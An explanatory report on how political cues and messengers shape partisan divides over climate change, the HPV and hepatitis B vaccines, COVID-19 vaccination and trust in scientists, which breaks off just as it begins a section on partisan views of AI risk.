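A Republican politician who speaks out on climate change may persuade independents and even Democrats, but those voters have little say in most Republican primaries, where a challenger can use the statement as evidence of disloyalty. The politician bears this risk alone, while every supporter of climate policy benefits if the statement narrows the national divide. Republicans in closely fought districts have more reason to speak up, but they also lose their seats more often. Carlos Curbelo of Florida, whom Benegal and Scruggs name as a promising messenger, proposed a carbon tax in July 2018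 and lost to a Democrat that November.

Campaigns therefore rely on people with less to lose. None of the four messengers in the Yale advertisements held elected office. They can speak more freely in retirement, but the signal may be weaker because a retired general or former congressman is no longer risking a career. Inglis has campaigned on climate change for so long that some Republicans may count him as part of the other side.

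Politicians can lower the risk by acting together. In 2021 a group of House Republicans formed the Conservative Climate Caucus. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* (2021) describes the caucus alongside Inglis's advertising campaign. Voters can see from its membership that a position is acceptable within the party, and a challenger would find it harder to single out one of many members than a lone dissenter. Inglis told the newspaper that when he entered Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, and he had looked no further.

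## Two vaccines compared: hepatitis B and HPV

Climate change took about two decades to divide American voters. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, met organised opposition within months of its approval in June 2006. Yet Americans had already accepted a similar vaccine against hepatitis B, which also spreads through sex, among other routes, and can cause liver cancer. Federal advisers had recommended that vaccine for every newborn since 1991. Dan Kahan, who developed the theory of cultural cognition, used the two vaccines to argue that public reaction depends heavily on how people first hear about a risk.

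### Doctors for one vaccine, legislators for the other

According to *Key Insight*, a summary by Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, vaccines normally join the childhood schedule through guidelines that health officials write outside politics. The hepatitis B vaccine followed this route in most states. Parents usually heard about it from a paediatrician, and most paediatricians recommended it whatever their own values. While state legislatures were arguing about HPV, the national vaccination rate for hepatitis B stayed above 90%. By 2013, only about 57% of girls aged 13 to 17 had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine, according to the annual survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Part of the difference is due to school requirements, which most states had for hepatitis B and hardly any had for HPV.

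Merck wanted to establish its HPV vaccine before regulators approved a competing product from GlaxoSmithKline. It applied for fast-track review, which is open only to products for serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, but only women get it, so the first approval covered only girls and women. Merck also financed a national campaign for state laws that would require the vaccine for school. In June 2006 the CDC recommended the vaccine for all girls aged 11 or 12, and three months later Michigan legislators introduced a bill to make it compulsory. As a result, many parents first heard of the vaccine through news about a political fight over requiring schoolgirls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted disease.

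Most bills to require the HPV vaccine failed. Legislators in 24 states and the District of Columbia considered a requirement, but by 2010 only the District and Virginia, where Merck planned to build a plant for the vaccine, had adopted one. New Mexico's legislature passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it. Only three jurisdictions required the vaccine ten years after its approval, according to George Mason University's *Public Health Implications of Mandating the HPV Vaccine* (2016).

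In February 2007 Texas Governor Rick Perry, a conservative Republican, ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated against HPV, which made Texas the first state with a requirement. Observers thought his support might weaken conservative opposition elsewhere, as a counter-stereotypical endorsement should. Then reporters revealed that Merck had contributed to his 2006 re-election campaign, which gave Texans another possible explanation for his position. The legislature, which Perry's party controlled, passed a bill overturning the order, and he dropped his threat to veto it.

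### Kahan's matched and mismatched experts

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why*, tested whether people judge the vaccine by the apparent values of the experts who discuss it. They recruited 1,538 American adults from a national panel in 2007 and placed each of them on two scales:

- **Hierarchy or egalitarianism**, measured by 12 statements. One blamed many social problems on the decline of families in which the man works and the woman stays at home.
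- **Individualism or communitarianism**, measured by 18 statements. One held that society works best when it lets people take responsibility for their own lives.

The researchers expected hierarchical people to worry that vaccinating girls would condone sex outside marriage, and individualists to resent a government requirement. They therefore predicted that hierarchical individualists would see the most risk and egalitarian communitarians the least. They measured these views with seven questions about safety, benefits and sexual behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores meant more perceived risk relative to benefit.

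All participants read that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination of girls and others opposed it. One group of 254 answered the questions immediately, while another 252 first read opposing arguments side by side. The argument in favour was that the vaccine protected against the strains behind 70% of HPV-related cancers and that regulators had certified it as safe. The argument against was that cervical cancer made up less than 1% of cancers, that the vaccine might have unknown side effects, and that vaccinated girls would feel protected and take more sexual risks.

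The remaining 1,032 people read the same arguments, but each argument came with a photograph of a fictional policy expert and a list of his books. One expert had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. Kahan and colleagues had shown the experts to other people beforehand to check that readers would guess each expert's intended values. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison. A computer assigned experts to arguments at random, which produced 12 pairings.

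To analyse the pairings, the researchers plotted participants and experts on the hierarchy and individualism scales and measured the distance between each participant and each expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman scores 3 on both scales. The opponent of vaccination scores 3 on hierarchy and 3.5 on individualism, so he is 0.5 away from her. The supporter scores 1.8 and 1.4, so he is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 away. She is therefore 1.5 closer to the opponent. Kahan and colleagues estimated that each point of extra closeness to the opponent raised perceived risk by 0.19, so she should rate the vaccine about 0.29 points riskier than if both experts were equally distant from her.

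The table gives their estimates for people moderately far towards each end of both scales. "Matched" means that the expert who shared a person's values made the argument that people with those values were inclined to accept, and "mismatched" means that this expert made the opposing argument.

| Perceived risk of HPV vaccination (1–4) | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
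|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Matched experts | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Mismatched experts | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Reading balanced arguments raised perceived risk by 0.71 points among hierarchical individualists and by 0.30 among egalitarian communitarians, which widened the gap between them. The gap was widest when the experts argued the positions expected from their values, and swapping the experts cut it by 0.67 points. The gap between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists followed a similar pattern, at 0.62 points with matched experts and almost zero with mismatched ones.

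A health campaign could not simply copy the mismatched pairing. Swapping the experts lowered perceived risk by 0.34 points in one group but raised it by 0.33 in the other, so the average stayed at about 2.85. About half of the convergence came from worrying people who had trusted the vaccine. The two shifts are similar partly because the statistical model assumed that closeness to an expert had the same effect on everyone, so the model can't show whether a conservative who supports vaccination reassures people more than a liberal who opposes it alarms them.

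Kahan and colleagues still advised against staging surprising endorsements. Campaigners rarely control who says what, and an audience that suspects manipulation may become more opposed, which the researchers thought had happened with Perry. They preferred an open debate with people of varied values on both sides. The table's row for equally close experts is the closest to this, and the gap there was 0.33 points smaller than with matched experts.

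### What news of a dispute does

Every participant in Kahan's experiment learned that experts disagreed, so none of its conditions resembled the quiet introduction of the hepatitis B vaccine. Even when the opposing experts were equally close to participants' values, the gap was three times as wide as among people who read no arguments. *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010) made the comparison that Kahan's experiment lacked, between agreement and disagreement.

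In the summer of 2009, when the HPV vaccine was seldom in the news, researchers showed 598 Americans one of two invented news items about a bill to require it. In one, politicians and medical experts supported the bill. In the other, they disagreed about it, but the item gave no reasons for the opposition. Support for a school requirement was 37.3% among those who read about agreement and 22.8% among those who read about controversy. The difference was just as clear among people with above-average support for vaccines in general.

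The experiment had no group that read nothing, so news of controversy may have reduced support, news of agreement may have raised it, or both. Gollust and colleagues also changed the politicians' and the doctors' positions together, so it is impossible to tell whose disagreement mattered. They compared parents with non-parents, and people who had heard of HPV with those who had not, but they did not compare parties, so the result shows the effect on average support but not on the partisan gap.

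The groups did not differ in their opinions of vaccines in general, which Gollust and colleagues took as some reassurance that a dispute about one vaccine need not damage opinions of others. The groups also did not differ significantly in their willingness to get the vaccine or have a daughter vaccinated, but only 50 participants were eligible to answer that question.

### Other explanations for the difference

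Comparing the two vaccines cannot isolate what made the HPV vaccine controversial. The HPV vaccine was newer, went only to girls, and arrived 15 years later, when cable news was more partisan. Its manufacturer also lobbied for it. *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010) lists the vaccine's newness and the sexual transmission of the virus among the factors that kept states from requiring vaccination.

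The most obvious rival explanation is the HPV vaccine's link to sex. Kahan's group concedes that this explanation is "not wrong" but calls it incomplete, because hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted and its vaccine caused no comparable fight. The reply is only partly convincing, since few parents think about sex when a nurse vaccinates a newborn, but it is stronger for older children. From the mid-1990s the CDC's advisers also recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for 11- and 12-year-olds who had missed it, the same age at which girls were later offered the HPV vaccine. That recommendation caused no national dispute, but it also applied to boys and did not single out girls' behaviour.

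Kahan's scales can be criticized too, because several of their statements are close to political opinions. No special theory of culture is needed to expect that answers to a statement about women's roles will predict unease about a vaccine for girls. In the 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had objected that older scales of this kind explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risk. In the experiment with named experts, values and closeness to the experts together explained 7% of the variation in perceived risk. The evidence that arguments widened the gap is also modest, since their extra effect was significant only for the two scales combined and not for either alone.

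Kahan and colleagues defend their scales by citing earlier surveys in which the scales predicted risk perceptions better than education, income or political ideology did. Their experiment is a better defence. Similar wording in the scales and the outcome questions might explain why hierarchical people worried more, but not why people with the same values answered differently when the photograph and book list above an argument changed. The different answers don't prove that people reasoned badly, however, because they may have had sensible grounds for trusting one expert more than the other, as Druckman and McGrath argued about climate change.

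The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* calls the HPV controversy "foreseeable and foreseen". Medical Xpress (2013) reported Kahan's view that neglecting research on science communication had endangered the value of the science. If he is right, an accepted vaccine should also become divisive once politicians and rival experts argue about it publicly. Something close to this happened to the hepatitis B vaccine in 2025.

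### The newborn dose enters politics

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed and replaced the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the expert panel that advises the CDC. In September President Trump said that newborns did not need the hepatitis B vaccine because the disease is sexually transmitted. The same argument had been available since 1991, but no party leader had made it prominently.

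On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to end the universal recommendation for a dose at birth. HHS's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025) reports that parents would decide for themselves if the mother had tested negative for the virus. Manatt's *ACIP Votes to End Universal Hepatitis B Birth Dose Recommendation* reports that Trump directed health agencies the same day to review the whole childhood schedule and consider matching it to those of countries such as Denmark. The CDC accepted the committee's advice, and in January 2026 the health department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

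Medical groups sued over the committee's new membership, its hepatitis B vote and the shorter schedule (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). On 16 March a federal judge blocked the changes and found that Kennedy had probably broken federal procedures in remaking the committee (PBS, *Judge blocks RFK Jr. from scaling back childhood vaccine recommendations*, 2026). The government appealed the part of the ruling about the committee, and in October appeal judges questioned the order's legal basis (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). Kennedy had still not named new members that month (the Guardian, relayed by UA.News, *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*).

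By then Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the vaccine's safety, though most people in both parties still did. In January 2026, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told KFF, a health research organisation, that they were confident it was safe. That 24-point gap was smaller than the 30-point gap for flu vaccines and less than half the gap for COVID-19 vaccines. The flu gap shows that the parties can divide over a vaccine that has nothing to do with sex. The poll has no comparable figure from before 2025, so it can't show how much of the hepatitis B gap was new.

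Other surveys suggest that the committee had chosen an issue on which public support was weak. Just before the vote, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* reported that 77% of Americans, including 90% of Democrats, would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. But the same survey found that only 35% favoured giving it at birth, according to *Three-fourths of Americans support hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, poll finds*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Few parents had acted on any doubts. Montero (2025), in *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*, reports that 5% had skipped the vaccine entirely and 4% had delayed a dose, a total of 9%, about the same as in 2023.

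Hospital records show a larger change, but the committee's vote cannot have caused all of it. Hep, a magazine about hepatitis, reported a 2026 study in which the share of newborns vaccinated rose from 67.5% in January 2017 to 83.5% in February 2023, then fell to 73.2% by August 2025. The decline began more than two years before Kennedy replaced the committee. The researchers could not identify a single cause but noted that the decline coincided with intense public argument about childhood vaccines after the pandemic.

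A separate analysis of 1.3 million births found that the share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B within a day of birth had fallen from about 80% in 2020–22 to 65.6% in June 2026, according to HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026). The court had blocked the new policy three months earlier, but uptake had not returned to its former level.

Babies whose mothers were known to carry the virus provide better evidence that the vote itself affected vaccination. The committee had not changed its advice for them. Without prompt protection, an infected newborn has a 90% chance of lifelong infection. Their vaccination rate stayed at 97% to 98% through 2025 but fell to 93.9% in the first half of 2026. Parents or hospital staff may have taken the vote as a general warning about the vaccine, although the records do not show why any dose was missed.

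Gollust and colleagues did not find this kind of spillover in 2009. Their participants read one short news item about one vaccine, whereas Americans after 2020 heard years of argument about several. Republican support for requiring the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in schools fell from 79% in 2019 to 52% in a later survey, according to CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*. The 2009 result may still hold for a brief dispute.

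The events of 2025 and 2026 fit Kahan's claim that political conflict can damage trust in a vaccine people had long accepted, but they also show that the quiet route he favoured depends on health agencies staying out of such conflict. Merck had bypassed the agencies by taking its HPV vaccine to state legislatures. In 2025 the conflict came from the agencies, after a political appointee had replaced their advisers. Paediatricians could still recommend the newborn dose of hepatitis B vaccine, but only by contradicting the government's advisers.

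## COVID-19: endorsements by party leaders, experts and a scientific journal

Politicians were arguing about COVID-19 vaccines during a presidential campaign, before the vaccines existed, whereas paediatricians had introduced the hepatitis B vaccine quietly in the 1990s. As a result, researchers could test endorsements by party leaders while people were still deciding whether to get vaccinated. One team counted doses instead of survey answers.

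### How the party gap opened

In May 2020, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably take a vaccine if one were available. By September both figures had fallen by 21 points. President Trump was promising quick approval, and critics feared that he would press regulators to hurry. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said in an October debate that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it but not if Trump did. After he lost the election, confidence recovered among Democrats but mostly not among Republicans. In February 2021, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received a dose or planned to, a gap of 27 points, up from 14 the previous May.

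Vaccination rates followed people's intentions. In October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated, according to figures cited in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). Republicans made up 60% of the adults who were still unvaccinated late that month. By early autumn, counties that had voted heavily for Trump had COVID-19 death rates nearly three times as high as those that had voted heavily for Joe Biden, although the two groups of counties also differ in age and access to hospitals.

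*Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, says that for some people the decision to get vaccinated became a way to express political identity. The KFF poll of January 2026 showed that the gap between the parties had outlasted the emergency.

### Republican endorsements and the intention to get vaccinated

In the spring of 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues, including James Druckman, David Rand and Robb Willer, tested whether Republican leaders could persuade unvaccinated Republicans to get vaccinated (*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, 2021). They randomly assigned 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to see an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders (including Trump), an endorsement by Democratic leaders (including Biden), or neutral material on another subject.

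People who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions that were 5.7% higher than those of the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those of people who saw the Democratic endorsement. The Democratic endorsement therefore had little effect on intentions, but Republicans who saw it were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated and had more negative attitudes to the vaccine than the neutral group. Pink and colleagues also found that people who saw the Republican endorsement were more likely to think that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, and this belief statistically accounted for the effect. This fits the idea that people learn something about their party from a party cue.

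In surveys, Larsen and colleagues asked unvaccinated Republicans how much confidence they had in different sources of advice about the vaccine. The answers suggest why Trump in particular might be persuasive.

| Unvaccinated Republicans with "a great deal of confidence" in advice from | March/April 2021 | August/September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 39% | 40% |
| Their personal doctor | 35% | 23% |
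| The scientific community | 16% | 11% |
| Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert | 14% | 11% |
| Joe Biden | 10% | 8% |

The fall in confidence in doctors among unvaccinated Republicans may have happened because those who trusted their doctor took the vaccine over the summer and left the group, and not because anyone changed their mind. Doctors are less able to persuade the people a late campaign has to reach than those an early one reaches.

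Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert giving facts about it, or neither. Compared with the control group, those who watched Trump were 85% more likely to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. The expert's video made no clear difference, although focus groups had suggested that the expert would do better than Trump. The 85% is a change in a ratio, not a rise of 85 percentage points, and it is very imprecise because each group had only about 130 people.

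Not every study found Trump's endorsement so effective. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a randomised trial from 2022, sampled unvaccinated people in April 2021, when half of American adults had already had a dose. It found only weak evidence that Trump's endorsement helped, and his endorsement was not clearly more effective than all the alternatives. There was also a hint that Fauci was especially unconvincing to conservatives.

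*Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports an experiment from October 2020, before the presidential election, in which about two-thirds of the control group intended to get vaccinated. Hearing that Trump endorsed the vaccine lowered the share intending to get vaccinated by 9.2 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. Fauci's endorsement raised the share by 5.5 points, and its effect did not differ between the parties. When people heard both endorsements, Fauci's offset the negative effect of Trump's.

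The difference in audiences makes the results easier to reconcile. In October 2020 the sample included Democrats, many of whom suspected an election stunt. By the spring of 2021, most Democrats had been vaccinated or were about to be, and Trump was out of office, so his endorsement could put off fewer people. A campaign that used him in 2020 would have needed to keep the message away from Democrats, which is hard when the messenger is the president. Using him in late 2021 carried much less risk.

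### Trump's endorsement as a YouTube advertisement

In October 2021, Larsen and colleagues used Trump's support for the vaccines in a 27-second advertisement edited from existing news clips. He had expressed that support in interviews but did little to publicize this after leaving office. YouTube viewers could skip the advertisement after five seconds, so it opened with a three-second clip of a presenter on a Utah Fox station saying that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated. Trump then told the Fox News presenter Maria Bartiromo that he would recommend the vaccine, including to people who had voted for him. The video ended with the words "Your vaccine is waiting for you", which the researchers chose because people had responded well to a similar phrase about flu vaccines.

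The researchers randomised whole counties because the CDC published vaccination records by county. They left out counties where more than half of residents were fully vaccinated, counties with more than a million people, and places with unreliable records, including all of Texas. They sorted the remaining 2,168 counties into 20 groups with similar populations and vaccination rates, then randomly chose which counties in each group would see the advertisement. Usable data came from 1,014 of the 1,083 advertising counties and 1,018 of the 1,085 control counties.

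From 14 to 31 October, the advertisement ran 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million people, who saw it twice on average. Google's software placed it where it predicted people would keep watching, and it ran most often on Fox News' YouTube channel. In the average county, 41% of showings lasted at least ten seconds and 12% lasted to the end.

Larsen and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing how much cumulative first doses grew in the two sets of counties from a month before the campaign to a month after it. This comparison removes permanent differences between counties and national changes that affected every county on the same day. They estimated that the advertising led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county where it ran, or about 104,000 in all. The advertising in those counties cost $96,409, or roughly 93 cents per extra vaccination.

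These figures are very uncertain. The standard error of the county estimate is 79 vaccinations, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the campaign increased vaccinations. A two-tailed test would give about 0.19. Their lower bound, held with 90% confidence, is fewer than two extra vaccinations per county, at a cost of about $59 each.

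They defend the one-tailed test by arguing that the advertisement could hardly have stopped anyone from getting vaccinated. This is reasonable for October 2021, when nearly all Democrats had already had their doses, but the October 2020 experiment shows that a Trump endorsement can reduce people's willingness to take a vaccine.

The analysis also departed from the registered plan. After the campaign, the researchers added an adjustment for vaccinations growing faster in larger counties. They had a good reason, since the advertising counties had about 3,200 fewer people on average and would probably have added fewer doses anyway. But the result barely reached significance, and its dependence on a late choice makes it weaker. When the researchers measured vaccination as a percentage of residents and gave populous counties more weight, the effect was still positive but no longer significant,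 even at their lenient threshold.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. If the advertisement led to about 104,000 vaccinations among 6 million viewers, it persuaded one viewer in 58. About half of the residents of these counties had already had a first dose, so it would have had to persuade at least one in 30 of the unvaccinated viewers. That is a lot for a short video that most people skipped. Larsen and colleagues cite a review of 40 field experiments that found an average persuasive effect of zero for political campaign advertising. Their estimate that the advertisement saved 839 lives, at $115 each, also assumes that everyone who had a first dose completed the course.

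The advertising would have been good value even if its true effect was a tenth of the estimate, because each added vaccination would still have cost less than $10. State vaccine lotteries cost $68 or $82 per added vaccination in two studies that found them effective, and an experiment with American Medicaid patients found that payments of $50 did not increase vaccination.

The advertisement appeared to work better where Trump was popular but not overwhelmingly so. Counties where he won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016 gained 259 more vaccinations from the campaign than counties where he won more. Since the overall average gain was 103, this implies a gain of roughly 230 in the first group and about zero in the second. The difference is uncertain, but it is consistent with conservative crowds booing Trump when he recommended vaccines and boosters at events that autumn. In the most conservative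 places, people may have listened more to their neighbours than to a leader who disagreed with those neighbours.

The experiment had no advertisement with a different messenger. Larsen and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they may simply have made an effective advertisement, and that one without politicians might have done as well.

### Bipartisan and expert backing in seven countries

Trump's endorsement was aimed at one party's voters. A government that needs both parties to accept a policy might do better with endorsements from both sides, or from neither. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested this most directly in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*. In August 2020 they surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 3,318 Americans.

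Each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One focused on keeping case numbers down, with 18 months of restrictions, and the other on economic recovery, with looser restrictions for six months. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts who included the World Health Organization. The politicians varied by country, so Americans read about Democrats and Republicans, and Swedes read about the Social Democrats and the Moderates. People rated the plan as a whole and its rules on distancing, workplaces, contact tracing and travel, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from –3 to +3.

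In all seven countries, people preferred a plan from their own side's politicians to the same plan from the other side's. Plans from experts and bipartisan coalitions won broader support. Flores and colleagues put the overall advantage of these less partisan sources at 0.20, which is about 3% of the scale's range if the figure is in scale points. In Sweden it was 0.37, probably because Swedes also reacted more strongly to which party proposed the plan. The United States was not unusually polarised compared with the other countries.

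According to UC Santa Barbara's *The Politics of COVID*, a plan earned the most support when a bipartisan or neutral group backed it. This can happen even if no one likes a bipartisan plan better than one from their own party. Suppose, hypothetically, that people rate a plan 1.6 when their own party proposes it, 0.8 when the other party does, and 1.4 when both do. In an evenly split country, a plan from one party would average 1.2 and a joint plan 1.4, because the joint plan would lose less support on one side than it would gain on the other.

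Before showing the plan, the researchers asked people how much they trusted and liked each group, and how warmly they felt towards it. People generally liked and trusted the experts and their own side's politicians, and disliked and distrusted the other side's politicians. Leaf Van Boven, the study's senior author, told CU Boulder that people trusted and liked experts more than politicians, even those of their own party. Warmth was measured on another scale from –3 to +3, and each extra point towards whoever proposed a plan went with 0.20 points more support for it, or 0.25 in the United States. These feelings explained about 4% of the remaining variation in support, but this is only a correlation.

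The results held in a second experiment, on how to share out vaccines once they existed, with 2,463 of the same Americans interviewed between 30 October and 15 November 2020. Some people read a plan to vaccinate Americans before sending doses abroad, while others read a plan to distribute doses in proportion to each country's population until 20% of every population was protected. The interviews began four days before a bitter presidential election and continued after it, so bipartisan and expert backing helped even when partisan feeling was strong.

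Every plan in the study came from a named group, so the study cannot show whether a bipartisan coalition raises support above what an unattributed plan would get. Its title says that experts "depolarize" opinion, but the evidence shows only that opinion is less polarised when experts propose a plan than when one party does. A health agency that can keep politicians out of an announcement might do just as well. Where politicians are already involved, as with COVID-19 and climate change, the study's comparison between named groups is the relevant one.

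The invented coalition also faced no opposition, whereas a real one usually has critics in both parties. Flores and colleagues measured the effect of a united coalition but did not examine how to form one.

### When *Nature* endorsed Biden

Experts can reduce polarisation only while both parties see them as neutral. In the autumn of 2020, several scientific publications took sides in the presidential election. *Nature*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, endorsed Biden and criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. *The Lancet* and *Scientific American*, which had never endorsed a presidential candidate before, did the same, as did 81 American Nobel laureates.

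Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning about *Nature*'s political endorsement affects people's opinion of the journal. He surveyed 4,260 Americans between 28 July and 10 August 2021, as the Delta variant was spreading. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The other half read an equally long item about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the responses of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

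The table shows the effects in standard deviations. A fall of 0.85 would take an average person below about 80% of the sample.

| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | –0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | –0.63* | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | –0.13* | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | –0.16* | +0.02 |
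| Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Humans are causing climate change | –0.02 | +0.01 |

(An asterisk marks a two-tailed p-value below 0.05.)

Trump supporters had not been especially hostile to *Nature* beforehand. They rated it 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did on how well informed it was. After participants read about the endorsement, that gap was about three and a half times as wide, and the gap on impartiality had doubled.

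Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. People could choose *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, the share requesting *Nature*'s article was 37.1% in the control group and 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests did not clearly change. Because Trump supporters passed up information about their own health at a time when Americans were searching for it in record numbers, the drop suggests that they were doing more than expressing annoyance in a survey.

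Reading about *Nature*'s endorsement did not clearly change people's views of which candidate had handled or would handle the pandemic better, or which was better at using science. Any effect was probably smaller than 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment took place nine months after the election, when most people had settled opinions of both candidates. An endorsement might have persuaded a few undecided voters in October 2020, although few of *Nature*'s readers are undecided American voters.

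Before the experiment, Zhang asked people how likely they thought *Nature* was to have endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely, the loss of trust was two to three times as large as among those who were sure it had. If the message had only put people in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally. The pattern suggests that people learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it. Surprise helped the messenger in the vaccine advertisement, because Trump was contradicting what people expected of his side, but it hurt *Nature* because the endorsement revealed that the journal had a side.

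A loss of trust in a messenger does not necessarily extend to every claim it makes. After reading a statement attributed to *Nature* about the scientific consensus on climate change, Trump supporters who had been shown the endorsement were about as likely to believe the statement as those who had not. Zhang questioned people only once, so he could not tell how long the distrust lasted. He also showed the endorsement to everyone in the treatment group, whereas many Americans never heard of it in 2020, although conservative outlets did report on the wave of endorsements. His results are therefore a better guide to how an endorsement affects people who hear about it than to how much trust *Nature* actually lost.

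### How much advocacy scientists can afford

John Kotcher and colleagues had earlier found that scientists could advocate quite freely. In the summer of 2014 they asked 1,235 Americans to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts (The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*). The posts represented six levels of advocacy (Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*).

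Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, and even made a specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports only one exception, a post in favour of building nuclear power plants. Nuclear power tends to be more popular among Republicans, and climate action among Democrats. The post may therefore have hurt his credibility because it took a position on a divisive technology rather than because it sided with a party.

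Zhang argues that the two studies are compatible because Kotcher's scientist supported policies, whereas *Nature* endorsed a candidate. A reader can disagree with Wilson about power plants and still think he is honest, but an endorsement puts the journal on one side of every other dispute between the parties.

Other differences between the studies could matter. Wilson was an unknown individual, while *Nature* has a reputation to lose. Kotcher's fieldwork took place before Trump entered politics and before the pandemic turned health experts into political figures. If the researchers divided the 1,235 participants evenly among six posts, about 206 people read each one, and the study would often have missed effects smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would almost certainly have detected a drop across the whole sample as large as the one in Trump supporters' view of *Nature*,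 but could easily have missed one as small as Zhang found for scientists in general.

On the day Zhang's paper appeared, *Nature* replied in an editorial, *Should Nature endorse political candidates? Yes — when the occasion demands it* (2023). The journal accepted that endorsements have drawbacks and may fail to persuade, but argued that staying silent has drawbacks too, and that Trump's record in office had left it no acceptable alternative. This is mainly a moral argument, which an experiment cannot refute, because a journal may decide that it has a duty to state its view of a candidate whether or not anyone changes their mind. But if the purpose is to get more people to follow scientific advice, Zhang's evidence counts against an endorsement, because the people who lost trust were those least likely to be vaccinated.

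### Trust in scientists since the pandemic

Republicans' trust in scientists fell sharply after the first months of the pandemic. In April 2020, 85% of them told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That share was down to 61% in October 2023 and had recovered slightly to 66% in October 2024, compared with 88% of Democrats.

Endorsements by journals can explain only a small part of this decline. Even among Trump supporters who had just read about *Nature*'s endorsement, trust in scientists in general fell by no more than 0.16 standard deviations. Disputes over school closures, masks and compulsory vaccination affected far more people, and many of these disputes involved scientists who were advising governments or defending government decisions.

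The results for Fauci suggest how an expert can stop being seen as neutral. In October 2020, his endorsement of a vaccine worked about equally well among Republicans and Democrats. Six months later, only 14% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice, although this group was more sceptical than Republicans as a whole. By then he was Biden's chief medical adviser, and Fox News presenters regularly criticised him. He had not endorsed a candidate, so an expert who stays out of elections may still not seem neutral to both parties.

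## AI risk: how the views of the two parties have moved

COVID-19 divided Democrats and Republicans within months. Artificial intelligence (AI) took longer to divide them, and for several years state legislators from both parties voted for the same AI laws. During that time, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, and the parties also disagreed about how far the government should control AI.

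### How early AI laws kept or lost Republican votes

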